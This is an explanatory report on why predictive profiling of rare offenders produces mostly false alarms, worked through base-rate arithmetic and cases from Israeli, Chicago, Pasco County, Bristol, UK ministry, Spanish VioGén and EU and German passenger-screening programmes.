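| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |

Wainer and Savage work through the case in the bottom row, with 3,000 terrorists among 300 million people, and find that about 999 of every 1,000 suspects are innocent.

### Raising the threshold

Most models only rank people, and the agency sets the threshold for flagging them, according to *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), a National Research Council study by an expert committee that advised the US government. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more attackers. How many more depends on how well the model separates attackers from everyone else.

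The table compares two imaginary models in the population of one million. It assumes that the scores of attackers and of harmless people follow bell curves of the same width. The excellent model, which is the software from the first example, would rank a random attacker above a random harmless person 99.95 per cent of the time. The good model would do so 92 per cent of the time, which would be impressive for a forecast of human behaviour.

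| Harmless people flagged | Excellent model: attackers caught | Precision | Good model: attackers caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,999 (1%) | 99 | 1% | 37 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 94 | 9% | 14 | 1.4% |
| 100 (0.01%) | 82 | 45% | 4 | 4% |

A higher threshold makes the excellent model nearly usable, since almost half the people it flags are then attackers and it still catches 82 of the 100. At the same setting, the good model misses 96 attackers, and 24 of every 25 people it flags are harmless. The usual textbook example of a 99 per cent detector therefore makes the software look better than it is.

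*Dataveillance and the False-Positive Paradox* (2018) treats the choice as a budgeting problem, in which an agency decides how many terrorists it wants to catch and then looks for the cheapest system that will do it. But the agency would struggle to know how many it was catching, because it would investigate only the people it flagged. The National Research Council recommended also reviewing some low-ranked people, though it acknowledged that the chance of finding a terrorist among them was remote. If an agency raises its threshold, it will see false alarms fall at once but may not learn that it is missing more attackers until one of them attacks.

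### Too few attacks to learn from

A model learns to recognise attackers from past cases, and a rare crime provides few. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), Jonas, an IBM scientist, and Harper, of the libertarian Cato Institute, contrast terrorism with shopping and credit card fraud. Companies have millions of records of what customers buy, and banks see many thousands of known frauds a year. Major terrorist attacks came only once or twice every few years, and the attackers planned each one differently.

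With so few cases, a model can mistake coincidence for a warning sign. Suppose an agency has 1,000 facts about each of ten past attackers, and each fact is true of half the population. The chance that all ten attackers share a given fact by luck is 1 in 1,024. So even if none of the facts has anything to do with attacks, the agency should expect about one to be true of all ten attackers. With 100 attackers, such a coincidence would be practically impossible.

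The small number of attackers also makes the model hard to test. If the developers hold back ten attackers for testing and the model flags nine, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

Baggage screening is easier than identifying terrorists because travellers often pack forbidden items, sometimes by accident, and an inspector can open a bag to find out whether the machine was right. Airports can also plant test items. The National Research Council expected pattern-finding software to work well for baggage screening, but knew of no data set that correctly labelled both terrorists and ordinary people.

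An agency without examples can look for unusual behaviour instead. The committee expected little from this, because ordinary people often travel somewhere new, withdraw more cash than usual or phone a stranger. Collecting more data makes the problem worse. If software tracks 20 unrelated habits, and 5 per cent of people are unusual in each, 64 per cent of the population will be unusual in at least one. Jonas and Harper add that terrorists could escape such a search by behaving as normally as possible.

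### The dispute over mining data for terrorists

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies considered searching large databases for signs of terrorist planning. Jonas and Harper argued that the agencies should instead start from known suspects and follow the links to other people. The two hijackers the CIA already knew about had California driving licences in their real names, and one was in the San Diego phone book. Other hijackers had shared addresses, phone numbers, a credit card and a frequent flyer number when they booked their flights. Investigators who found the first two men could have reached some of the others, though Jonas and Harper admitted that this was easier to see in hindsight.

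Searching a whole population for terrorists is like testing everyone for a rare disease. If one person in 1,000 has the disease and the test is right 99 per cent of the time, testing 300 million people would find 297,000 of the 300,000 patients, but it would also send nearly three million healthy people for a biopsy. A search for terrorists with the same error rate would produce about three million false suspects, and investigators would have to take time away from real leads to check them.

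After the September 11 attacks, Hank Asher, owner of the data company Seisint, searched for people with characteristics that he thought might suggest terrorist ties, including ethnicity and religion. His list of the 1,200 biggest threats included five of the hijackers, so over 99 per cent of the names were wrong. By a rough calculation, hijackers were still about 66,000 times as common on the list as in the US population. But Asher chose his criteria when the attackers' identities were already public, so nobody can tell how well he would have done before the attacks.

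A National Research Council committee thought that success in detecting fraud was a reason to explore similar methods against terrorism, but called the terrorism problem vastly harder. A bank has fairly complete data, learns which transactions were fraudulent and can clear up most false alarms by contacting the customer, whereas an intelligence agency has scattered data and rarely learns who was a terrorist. The committee concluded that identifying terrorists automatically was neither feasible nor desirable, and that no agency should arrest or search anyone, or deny them a right, solely because of a data-mining result.

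It did describe a use for searches based on a known method of attack. These might uncover a plot that copied an earlier one, and terrorists who wanted to avoid them would have to try unproven methods. Bayes' rule supports this distinction. If analysts look only at people who have bought bomb-making chemicals that they don't need for work, the base rate in that group will be much higher than in the whole population, so a flag is more likely to be correct.

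In *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist*, Munk (2017) reviewed the research and concluded that algorithms do not work for detecting terrorists. He objected to the consequences of errors, the statistical quality of the predictions and the risk that a system would reinforce its own mistakes. The ratio in his title is possible but was not measured. A search that flagged every terrorist and 1 per cent of everyone else would reach it if one person in ten million were a terrorist, or about 30 people in a country of 300 million. In the example with 100 attackers among a million people, the ratio is 101 to one. Munk's ratio depends too much on assumptions to use as a general estimate, but even 101 false alarms for every attacker would overwhelm most investigators.

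### Israel's search for lone attackers

The Israel Security Agency has tried such a search under unusually favourable conditions. In January 2016, after a wave of knife and car attacks, it began using software to look for Palestinians who might attack alone. Ramati (2025), in *Do Algorithms Dream Up Electric Terrorists?*, reports that the agency narrowed the search to about 200,000 men and trained the model on more than 100 profiles of attackers. If 100 of those men were future attackers, a 99 per cent detector would have a precision of 4.7 per cent, nearly five times its precision in the population of one million.

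In his doctoral thesis, Nery Ramati, a lawyer who defended Palestinians in Israel's military courts, identified 104 people whom prosecutors indicted after the software had flagged them. None of their files contained a weapon, a witness or a confession to support the suspicion that they were planning an attack. Most of the evidence was their online posts. Some of the training data were also poor, because the profiles included people who were carrying a knife when soldiers arrested them and who said they only wanted to be arrested.

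Nadav Argaman, then head of the agency, said the system had helped stop hundreds of attacks. That is possible, because a warning or an arrest may have stopped someone before he made any plans, but the agency has not published evidence that would test the claim. Recorded attacks had already fallen from 601 in October 2015 to 237 in December, before the software was in use. Ramati found no statistically significant difference between the months before and after its introduction, though his test was simple and could have missed a real effect.

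The lack of supporting evidence in the 104 files is more informative. According to a former agent, the agency arrested only people it thought a warning would not stop, so these should have been its strongest cases. But Ramati did not have the files of people held without trial, and the evidence against some of them may have been better. His conclusion that the software did little better than picking politically active young men at random is stronger than his evidence supports.

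He also found that the software issued as many warnings after the violence subsided as before. If so, its precision almost certainly fell, because there were fewer attackers to find with the same number of warnings.

### What better models can change

Current AI models weaken some of these objections. The National Research Council noted in 2008 that much of the information about terrorists is in free text, video and audio. Software can now read and summarise such material in many languages. It can also match aliases and collect one person's records from several databases. The council's committee favoured such tools because they do not need examples of past attackers.

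Better models could therefore lower the false positive rate and make each false alarm quicker to clear. If checking each of the 10,098 people flagged in the first example took two working days, one investigator would need about 92 years to check them all. If software gathered the evidence and left an hour's work on each person, the investigator would need less than six years.

No model can change the base rate or supply examples of attacks that never happened. Developers can train a model on fictional terrorists, but it will then learn the developers' assumptions about how terrorists behave. A model also cannot find a plan in the data if the attacker has not yet made one or has left no trace of it.

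The high accuracy reported for newer systems does not solve this problem. *Terrorism Forecasting*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, cites a deep-learning model that was between 96 and over 99 per cent accurate at predicting the occurrence and type of attacks in historical data. Picking attackers out of a population is a different task, and 99 per cent accuracy at that would still produce the 9,999 false alarms.

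### Predicting shootings in Chicago

Supporters of prediction have long replied that critics apply the wrong standard. Taipale (2007) told the US Senate that counterterrorism needs predictive tools, and that technology and policy can be designed together to protect both privacy and security. Princeton CITP's *Twenty-First Century Wiretapping* discusses programmes in which software selects messages for human analysts to read. A false alarm in these programmes invades someone's privacy, but it need not lead to an arrest.

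The best evidence for this reply comes from research on shootings. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) used Chicago police records to estimate who would be shot in the next 18 months. They trained a model on earlier years and tested it on a period starting in April 2018, using 327,181 people who had recently been arrested at least once or reported as victims at least twice.

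Of the 500 people with the highest scores, 83 (16.6 per cent) were shot within 18 months, 106 times the rate for the whole city. (An earlier version by Heller and colleagues gave 13 per cent and 130 times.) The other 417 were not shot, so about five out of six flags were wrong, but a one in six chance of being shot is still a very high risk.

Recall was only 2 per cent, meaning that the 500 people included 2 per cent of the city's 4,244 shooting victims. When the team extended the list to 4,244 people, 486 of them were shot, which raised recall to 11.5 per cent and lowered precision to the same figure. A third of all victims had too little recent contact with the police to receive a score.

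The team predicted who would be shot because records of victims are much better than records of offenders. Hospitals in Illinois must report gunshot wounds to the police, but fewer than 10 per cent of non-fatal shootings in Chicago led to an arrest in the early 2010s. The predicted risks were about right on average for each racial group, but error rates among the people flagged can still differ between groups.

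A more advanced algorithm helped only a little. The 4,244 people each model ranked highest included 486 victims for the team's machine learning model, 443 for ordinary linear regression with the same data, and 419 for a regression with only ten pieces of information about each person.

The Chicago data included thousands of shootings to learn from, and the base rate was about 1 in 640 over 18 months. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the same 106-fold improvement would give a precision of only about 1 per cent. The study therefore shows that rare violence can sometimes be predicted well enough to act on, but it offers little support for searching a population for terrorists.

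### When to act on a weak prediction

Whether a precision of 17 per cent is enough depends on what happens to the people flagged. Let p be the chance that a flag is right, B the benefit of acting if it is right, and H the harm of acting if it is wrong. Acting is better than doing nothing when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

or, equivalently, when p is greater than H / (B + H).

Suppose a person has a 17 per cent chance of shooting someone within 18 months, and preventing a shooting is worth 1,000 points. A support visit that leads to help with work and housing might prevent one shooting in ten, so visiting someone who would otherwise shoot is worth 100 points. An unneeded visit does 2 points of harm because it wastes some time and may embarrass the person. Detention for the whole period would prevent the shooting, but detaining a harmless person would do 500 points of harm by taking away 18 months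 of freedom and perhaps a job and a home.

| | Support visit | Detention |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if the flag is right (B) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harm if it is wrong (H) | 2 | 500 |
| Expected benefit (17% × B) | 17 | 170 |
| Expected harm (83% × H) | 1.7 | 415 |
| Lowest chance that justifies acting | 2% | 33% |

The visit is clearly worthwhile but the detention is not, even though both rest on the same prediction. The points are judgements, and someone who valued liberty more would require a chance much higher than 33 per cent before detaining anyone.

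Heller and colleagues value the harm of one shooting at about $2.3 million. By their estimate, a programme that halved the risk of being shot for the 500 people the model ranks at highest risk would be worth up to $190,900 per person. They warn that even an offer of help can stigmatise or endanger someone if officials handle it badly. They also oppose using the scores to direct the police, because the model predicts victims and nobody knows how well it would predict offenders.

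An agency that wants to expand a programme should apply the rule to the people it would add, not to the average of everyone flagged. In Chicago, the people ranked 501st to 4,244th had a 10.8 per cent chance of being shot, so help that was worthwhile for the first 500 would probably be worthwhile for them too.

When the possible attack is very large, the rule can have the uncomfortable consequence of favouring the detention of many people who pose no threat. If preventing an attack were worth 100,000 points, detaining each of the 10,098 people flagged in the first example would have an expected benefit of about 980 points and an expected harm of 495, even with a precision of only 0.98 per cent. The rule would therefore favour detaining them all. Some officials reason this way. A retired Israeli agent told Ramati that the result was great if just one of the thousands of people his agency approached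 would have attacked and did not.

But the rule only compares acting with doing nothing, and an agency usually has other options. It could investigate the 10,098 people first, which would burden the 9,999 harmless ones far less than detention. The National Research Council wanted programmes to meet a stricter standard than being better than nothing, because officials under political pressure after an attack may rush out a programme without fully considering whether it works or how it affects privacy. Mass detention would also make families and neighbours distrust the police and so less likely to report a real plot, a harm the calculation leaves out. The law may forbid such detention regardless of the calculation's result.

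### When a second check helps

A second check can greatly raise precision if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Suppose the agency runs another 99 per cent test on everyone it has flagged. The test confirms 98 of the 99 attackers and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the 9,999 harmless people, or about 100. Precision rises from 1 per cent to 49.5 per cent, and the agency misses only one more attacker. A third independent test would raise precision to about 99 per cent.

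Two tests are independent in this sense if a harmless person wrongly flagged by the first is no more likely than any other harmless person to be wrongly flagged by the second. In medicine, a biopsy comes close to this because it examines the tissue itself rather than reinterpreting the original test. Similarly, police could interview someone who knows the suspect or check whether he really bought the chemicals in question.

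If both checks use the same faulty records, the second mostly repeats the first one's errors. Suppose 80 per cent of the false alarms arose because a database merged the records of two people with similar names. A second program that reads the same database will flag all of those roughly 8,000 people again, and precision will rise only to 1.2 per cent. The National Research Council found that linking records is surprisingly error-prone. A human reviewer may also add little, since its committee warned that analysts, especially inexperienced ones, may accept the computer's answer because that seems safer.

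READI, a Chicago programme that offered services to men at high risk of gun violence, combined two more independent sources. A model related to the one by Heller and colleagues identified some of the men from police data, and outreach workers referred others whom they knew from the neighbourhood. The programme gave the police no information about the men. Serious violence fell among the outreach workers' referrals, but only among those whom the model had also rated as high-risk. This suggests that the referrals and the model's ratings each contained information that the other lacked, although it is evidence about who benefited from help rather than who would otherwise have been shot.

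## Scoring individuals as future offenders or victims

READI kept its risk scores from the police. When police hold the scores, they also decide how to act on a high score. In Chicago, a man could be offered social services or face tougher prosecution because of the same score.

### Building a score

Most person-based scores start with someone's contacts with the police, including arrests and any crimes in which they were the victim. Analysts may add the person's associates, usually people arrested at the same time, and records from schools, landlords and social workers. They then look at people whose later history they know and calculate how much more often those with each feature went on to offend or become victims.

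Logistic regression, the traditional method, multiplies a person's odds by a factor for each feature. Suppose the odds that a typical person in the police records will shoot someone or be shot within 18 months are 1 to 200, and that being under 21 doubles the odds, a weapons arrest triples them, and an earlier gunshot wound quadruples them. A 20-year-old with both the arrest and the wound has odds of 24 to 200, or a chance of about 11 per cent. The largest multiplier is for the wound, which another person inflicted on him. If he has since moved away and found a job, his score will be the same unless somebody recorded the change.

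A high score may lead to a home visit, a referral to social services, closer supervision or a place on a list of suspects. An 11 per cent chance of violence could easily justify an offer of help, but under the cost rule it would rarely justify detention.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago's police began scoring people in 2012 and received $3.8 million in federal grants for the work, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020). A team at the Illinois Institute of Technology wrote six successive versions of the model. The first estimated a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim from only two inputs: how many of the person's associates, meaning people arrested with them, later became homicide victims, and how many associates of those associates did. It gave more weight to recent links.

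In March 2013 police headquarters adjusted the model's ranking using its own intelligence and gave district commanders a list of 426 names. It told them to act on the list but didn't say how. Saunders and colleagues interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts and found that most had simply told officers to contact the people listed. One district sent a commander and a charity worker to warn people that they were in danger. In more than two thirds of the presentations the researchers watched at management meetings, nobody mentioned the list.

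Headquarters had left out many people with similar scores, so Saunders and colleagues could compare the 426 people on the list with a matched group. Over the following year, being on the list made no measurable difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed. Listed people were 2.9 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though that estimate is based on only nine arrests. The police explained that after a shooting, officers searched this list of likely victims for suspects. Saunders and colleagues accept that some of those arrests may have solved shootings. But later versions of the model counted arrests for violent offences, so an arrest prompted by the list could also raise the person's next score. This would be a feedback loop acting on a person instead of a place, although nobody has measured how often it happened.

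Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year were on the list. About 0.7 per cent of the people listed were killed, about 230 times the rate among residents with no criminal record. Most of that difference came from choosing people with any arrest link to a homicide victim, since 0.4 per cent of the other 17,754 people with such a link were killed. Ranking people within that group at most doubled the rate.

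Upturn (2017), a research group, reported that the police contested RAND's conclusion that the pilot had failed to reduce gun violence. When the evaluation came out, the police also said they were already using the fifth version. The developers reported that 29 per cent of the 400 people ranked highest by a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. This would be a far better forecast than the first version's, and Heller and colleagues' results make it plausible. But if involvement included arrests, officers who searched the list for suspects could have helped the forecast come true. The inspector general found that neither the police nor RAND had evaluated versions two to five.

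By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score. The police scored everyone they had arrested in a four-year period, whatever the offence. This could include a driver arrested for speeding, but it left out gunshot victims with no arrests. The scores did not change between August 2016 and January 2019. Some records listed crimes dated after the person's death, or more weapons offences in the past four years than in the past ten.

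Every officer could look up the scores, but few had any training in what the scores meant. One district commander estimated that 95 per cent of the people with a score were gang members or associates, but only 16 per cent were confirmed members in police records. The sheriff's office, the mayor's office and prosecutors had all received scores, although senior staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access.

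The police used the scores to help choose people for visits offering social services, but a person who had received a visit could face harsher charges if police arrested them again. The model treated arrests the same whether or not they led to a conviction. A mistaken arrest could therefore raise an innocent person's score, the higher score could lead to a visit, and the visit could lead to a more serious charge at a later arrest.

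Filter's *The Lessons of Chicago's Disastrous "Crime Prediction" Experiment* cites a *Chicago Sun-Times* finding that Black residents made up 85 per cent of those with the highest score. Black residents accounted for 72.5 per cent of arrests in 2016. The police said that race was not a determining factor in the models, but arrests were among the main inputs.

Chicago shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal grant ended. The city had no plan to pay for the scores itself and had never obtained the model from the institute that developed it.

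### Home visits in Pasco County

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used a simple algorithm to draw up a list of "prolific offenders", many of them under 18. Deputies visited their homes repeatedly and looked for reasons to fine the families, such as long grass, missing house numbers, unvaccinated pets or tinted car windows. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024) quotes an email in which a deputy said the aim was to get people on the list "to move away or go to prison". A second deputy told a woman on camera that she was receiving citations because her son was on the list. A third described his main achievement of the year as helping to get people evicted from thirteen addresses.

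Wilson writes for the Institute for Justice, the law firm that represented the families, so these are probably the most damaging examples it found. Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024) quotes a spokeswoman for the sheriff's office who said in 2022 that the programme tried to connect past offenders with help and had reduced crime. Even if crime did fall, it might have fallen without the visits.

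The firm sued in 2021 on behalf of four residents, three of whom were parents of listed children (Institute for Justice, 2025). The sheriff's office told the court in 2023 that it was phasing out the list, and settled in December 2024, just before the trial. It admitted that the visits had exceeded what the Fourth Amendment permits officers to do at a private home, interfered with family relationships that the First Amendment protects, and violated the right to due process. It promised never to revive the programme, and a federal court can enforce that promise. The plaintiffs received $105,000 from a sheriffs' insurance fund, according to the local radio report *Pasco County Sheriff’s Office Settles Predictive Policing Case* (101.5 The Vibe).

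These admissions are much stronger evidence than the emails because they came from the defendant. They concern what deputies did at people's homes, not how well the algorithm worked. With a more accurate list, deputies would have done the same things at different homes, and parents would still have paid fines because of what an algorithm predicted about their children.

### Avon and Somerset and Bristol

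Bristol's scoring grew out of child protection. Gary Davies, a former police chief superintendent who ran the city council's family support team, wanted to spot families in trouble before they reached a crisis. A school might know that a child was missing lessons and the police might know that the child had recently witnessed violence at home, but neither fact alone would bring in a social worker. In 2016 the council and Avon and Somerset Police launched the Think Family Database, which holds records on nearly half a million people. The force also built at least 23 predictive models, some for use in the database, according to Liberty Investigates. The models scored people's risk of committing burglary, missing a court date, disappearing or suffering domestic abuse, among other things.

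One model scored children for risk of sexual exploitation. The charity Barnardo's supplied anonymised data on 1,000 known victims, and the model searched for children with similar characteristics or with links to suspected abusers. Persistent absence from school and mental health concerns raised a child's score. A second model, for children whom criminals might recruit, also used data on rent arrears and free school meals. Davies says social workers were already helping most of the children with the highest scores.

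The scores became worse when the force tried to extend them to children in all five council areas in its region. It could not reach data-sharing agreements with the councils other than Bristol, so it stopped using Bristol's council data and relied on its own records, which covered crimes but not school absence or family circumstances. One employee noticed that some people who had been victims of sexual offences in the past month now scored lower than burglars. Other staff said that children they knew to be vulnerable were missing from the results. A worker who used to check all 30 names on a list gave up because it took too long.

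By June 2023 the council had stopped using both models, which its staff had called unfit for operational use. A review that year by Social Finance, a non-profit, found that the shared database was useful and could speed up help for children, but that the risk scores were the weakest part of the project. The reviewers could not test the models because nobody could find the source code or the list of variables. Neither the council nor the police appear to have kept a record of why they stopped using them.

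Avon and Somerset released performance figures for 13 models. Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms, reviewed them for the journalists and found that most of the models had low precision. The precision of one burglary model stayed below 10 per cent for more than three years. The force replied that it had never deployed that model and that an automated audit had kept testing an old file. If so, officers never acted on the model's predictions. A precision of 10 per cent would also be 20 times better than chance if one person in 200 committed a burglary.

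The model in the force's Offender Management App, which is in use, has a different weakness. It misses two in three of the people who go on to offend, and one in four of the people it flags do not offend. If 300 people offended, it would miss 200 and flag the other 100, along with about 33 people who did not offend. Its precision, the share of flagged people who offend, is unusually high at 75 per cent. This is probably because the force appears to score only people linked to an offence in the past two years, a group with a high base rate of offending. Extra police attention may also raise the figure by uncovering more of these people's offences.

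Davies, who has retired, argues that the database helped to protect children and that the scores could have done little harm, because his staff neither understood nor valued them. He says the team had good intentions but too little capacity, and he sees a risk that workers elsewhere will follow a computer instead of their own judgement. Staff comments to Social Finance support his account, at least for the final years. But if staff ignored the scores, the scores didn't protect anyone either, so the best argument for the project is that it shared records. Debbie Watson, a professor at the University of Bristol who studies the project, believes the use of the scores seriously affected some young people. The missing records make it impossible to settle the matter.

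The council still scores children on their risk of leaving school without a job or further education, and the national government is considering predictive tools for youth justice. The Ministry of Justice's *Preventative Analytics for Youth Justice* (2026) summarises the first meeting of an advisory panel, held in late June. Members warned that children change quickly between the ages of 11 and 15, so an earlier trend may not continue. They also warned that describing a child in terms of risk can itself contribute to criminalisation. Some doubted whether services would have the staff to respond to a model's predictions.

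The ministry begins its case for acting early with the statistic that 80 per cent of prolific adult offenders received their first caution or conviction as children. A forecaster needs the reverse figure, the share of cautioned or convicted children who become prolific offenders. If 2,000 children had a record and 80 of them became prolific offenders, each child's chance would be only 4 per cent.

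### The British homicide-risk research

In 2021 the British prime minister asked the Ministry of Justice whether police data could help the Probation Service judge who might commit serious violence. Computing's *Government’s 'murder prediction' tool is based on ‘racist’ data* reports that the resulting work was called the Homicide Prediction Project until officials renamed it "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment". The study also counted offences that caused serious injury, so the original name was too narrow, but the new one does not say what the project was trying to predict.

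Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues (2025) studied 274,811 people in England and Wales who had a conviction and a full risk assessment before 2015. The ministry published the results in December 2025 as *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service*. The researchers used more than 1,500 pieces of information to predict who would be convicted of serious, non-sexual violence over the next nine years, and 4.2 per cent of the group were. The table shows how their preferred model performed on people whose data was not used to build it.

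| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Precision | 18.0% | 4.5% |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| Accuracy if the model flagged nobody | 95.5% | 98.1% |

The men the model flagged were four times as likely as the average man in the study to commit serious violence, but more than four in five of them did not. Among flagged women, the study's text puts the share who committed serious violence at 1 in 15, which seems to average the results on the data used to build the model and on new data. The new data are the fairer test, and there the share was 1 in 22. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the model flagged only about one in six of the violent men, even in the data used to build it.

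The most precise warning sign for men was violence in prison. Men under 25 who had assaulted prison staff were four times as likely as the average person in the study to commit serious violence later. The local police data, which had prompted the project, added nothing significant. They covered only about 8 per cent of the people studied, too few to test many ideas, so better data might still help.

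Campaigners objected most strongly to the police data. Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* reports that a data-sharing agreement with Greater Manchester Police covered between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including victims, witnesses and missing people. The agreement also described information about mental health, addiction and self-harm as expected to have significant predictive power. The Ministry of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023), a reply to questions about the project, says that the ministry acquired police data only on people with convictions. A convicted person can also appear in the records as a victim, which may explain part of the disagreement. The published study had local police data on only about 23,000 people, so the agreement seems to have allowed for much more data than the researchers used. The psychiatric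 and psychological problems in probation records were relatively weak predictors, though those data were limited.

Officials say that the project is research, that its predictions will not affect any individual, and that there are no plans to give them to the police. The published study does not contradict this, but its recommendations could change scores used in practice, because Setchi and colleagues want the prison and probation service to add prison behaviour to the risk tools it already uses. Staff completed 9,420 assessments with those tools in one week, according to Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*. The EU's ban on some person-based scores does not apply in England and Wales.

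Setchi and colleagues also compared the model's false positive rates for five ethnic groups. They found no clear differences after adjusting for each group's base rate and other characteristics, such as age. The adjustment matters because a difference in base rates can by itself produce a large difference in false positive rates.

### Who bears the errors

The base rate, precision and recall together determine the false positive rate. Suppose a share b of a group will offend. The correct flags then make up b × recall of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones, and these all fall on the harmless share, 1 − b. Dividing the wrong flags by the harmless people gives

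false positive rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in 2017, during a dispute over the fairness of COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use. In the following example, the software has 60 per cent precision and 60 per cent recall in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rate is twice as high in one group.

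| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will offend | 300 (30%) | 150 (15%) |
| Future offenders flagged | 180 | 90 |
| Everyone flagged | 300 | 150 |
| Harmless people flagged | 120 of 700 | 60 of 850 |
| False positive rate | 17.1% | 7.1% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a harmless person in group A is 2.4 times as likely to receive one. This can happen even if nobody used race or intended any difference. If the base rates differ and the software makes mistakes, it cannot have the same precision, recall and false positive rate in both groups.

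The police could instead equalise the false positive rates. If precision stayed at 60 per cent, recall in group A would have to fall to 25 per cent to bring its false positive rate down to 7.1 per cent. The software would then wrongly flag 50 harmless people in group A instead of 120, but it would find only 75 future offenders instead of 180. If those offenders' victims also belonged mostly to group A, the group would have fewer false alarms but less protection.

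Which of these outcomes is fairer depends partly on what happens to the people flagged, so it cannot be worked out from the identity alone. If they are offered housing and work, group A gets more help, and the people with most reason to complain may be the 60 future offenders in group B who were missed. If they get the kind of visit that Pasco's deputies made, most of the harm falls on group A's 120 harmless people.

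The identity also cannot show whether the base rates are correct. Suppose 30 per cent of each group offends, but police detect only half of the offenders in group B. The records will show base rates of 30 and 15 per cent, as in the table, and 150 of the 850 people in group B recorded as non-offenders will be undetected offenders. Some of the group's 60 false positives may then be correct predictions. Using convictions as the outcome, as Setchi and colleagues did, avoids counting arrests of innocent people, but it still misses offenders whom the police never catch.

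### A low score before a killing

Spain's police use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. Officers enter answers to a set of questions, and the software rates the risk of another attack. The rating guides how much protection she receives. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that Lobna Hemid's husband killed her in 2022, weeks after VioGén had rated her risk as low.

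A single killing cannot show that the ratings are inaccurate. Suppose 50,000 women have a low rating and a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed, while 1,000 have a high rating and a 1 in 250 chance. On average, five women with low ratings and four with high ratings will be killed. The ratings separate the two groups very well, since the risk is 40 times higher in the high-rated group, but five of the nine victims have a low rating. If women with low ratings get no protection, those five will have been left unprotected. Successful protection, like a successful patrol, also makes the ratings look less accurate than they are.

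When someone with a low score kills, the case becomes public and officials have to explain it. A wrong high score is much harder to expose, because nobody can prove that a person would not have offended, and many people never learn that they have a score. This gives agencies more reason to lower their thresholds than to raise them. John Pegram, who leads a police accountability group in Bristol, had to hire solicitors before Avon and Somerset Police would confirm that he was in the Offender Management App. He learned only in 2025 that the force had not given him a risk score, and he still does not know what other information it holds about him.

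## Screening air passengers, drivers and chatbot users

The models in Chicago and Bristol scored people already on record with the police or social services. Some agencies and companies instead screen everyone who books a flight, drives past a camera or types into a chatbot, and almost none of these people have given any cause for suspicion. Attackers and smugglers are rare in such large groups, so by Bayes' rule most matches will be false alarms unless the software makes very few mistakes.

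### Air passengers in the EU

An EU directive of 2016 requires airlines to send governments the *passenger name record* (PNR) of everyone who flies into or out of the EU. The airline creates this record at booking, and it can include the traveller's name, route, contact details, means of payment, baggage and companions. A government unit checks each record against police databases, such as lists of wanted people and stolen passports. The unit also looks for *patterns*, which are combinations of details that officials associate with terrorism or serious crime. A pattern for drug couriers, for example, might be a short trip from a certain airport, paid for in cash the day before departure.

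According to *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*, a commentary on the European Law Blog, governments may not use data that reveal a passenger's race, religion, political opinions or health, and a member of staff must review every match. If the reviewer confirms a match, staff alert border police or customs, who may question, search, secretly observe or arrest the passenger.

In 2018 and 2019, staff rejected the software's matches for at least five in six of the people it identified. The EU's Court of Justice repeated this European Commission figure in a 2022 judgment. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, treats it as ample evidence that automated analysis is unsuitable for preventing terrorism and serious crime in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*.

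That conclusion goes too far, because a match that a clerk dismisses takes away some of the passenger's privacy but need not lead to a search or a missed connection. But the figure may overstate the software's accuracy. A confirmed match means only that the passenger fits a database entry or a pattern, not that he was planning a crime, so the share of real threats could be well below one in six.

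Early results from Austria were much worse. The unit there had about 490 matches a day in the spring of 2019, according to EDRi. By mid-May it had confirmed 51 matches from 7.6 million records, and officials had intervened in 30 cases. The unit started work in March, so at that rate it must have had more than 36,000 matches by then and confirmed about one in 700. Many of the unconfirmed matches may have come from people who shared a name with a suspect.

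### Newer figures from Germany

The German government gives more recent figures in its answers to parliamentary questions from the Left party. The table uses two of these answers, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026). A case covers all the matches for one passenger on one flight.

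| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers (frequent flyers may count more than once) | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Cases from database matches | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Cases from pattern matches | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases that staff passed on after review | 89,982 | 100,406 |
| Share of cases passed on | 42% | 41% |
| Arrests | 1,525 | 1,556 |

Staff therefore rejected 59 per cent of cases in 2025, compared with at least 83 per cent of people in the older EU figure. The lower rate does not prove that the software has improved, because the German unit counts cases instead of people, and most of the alerts it passes on concern objects, such as passports reported lost or stolen. The unit forwarded 76,204 of these alerts in 2025, and the government has no analysis of what came of them.

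Very little of this work is prediction. Patterns produced under 2 per cent of the cases in 2025, or one case for every 38,000 passengers. All 1,556 arrests were of people the police already wanted to arrest. The arrests are good evidence that passenger records help police find fugitives, but they do not show whether a pattern can pick out an unknown terrorist or smuggler. The government does not publish how many pattern matches its staff confirmed, or what officers found when they stopped those passengers.

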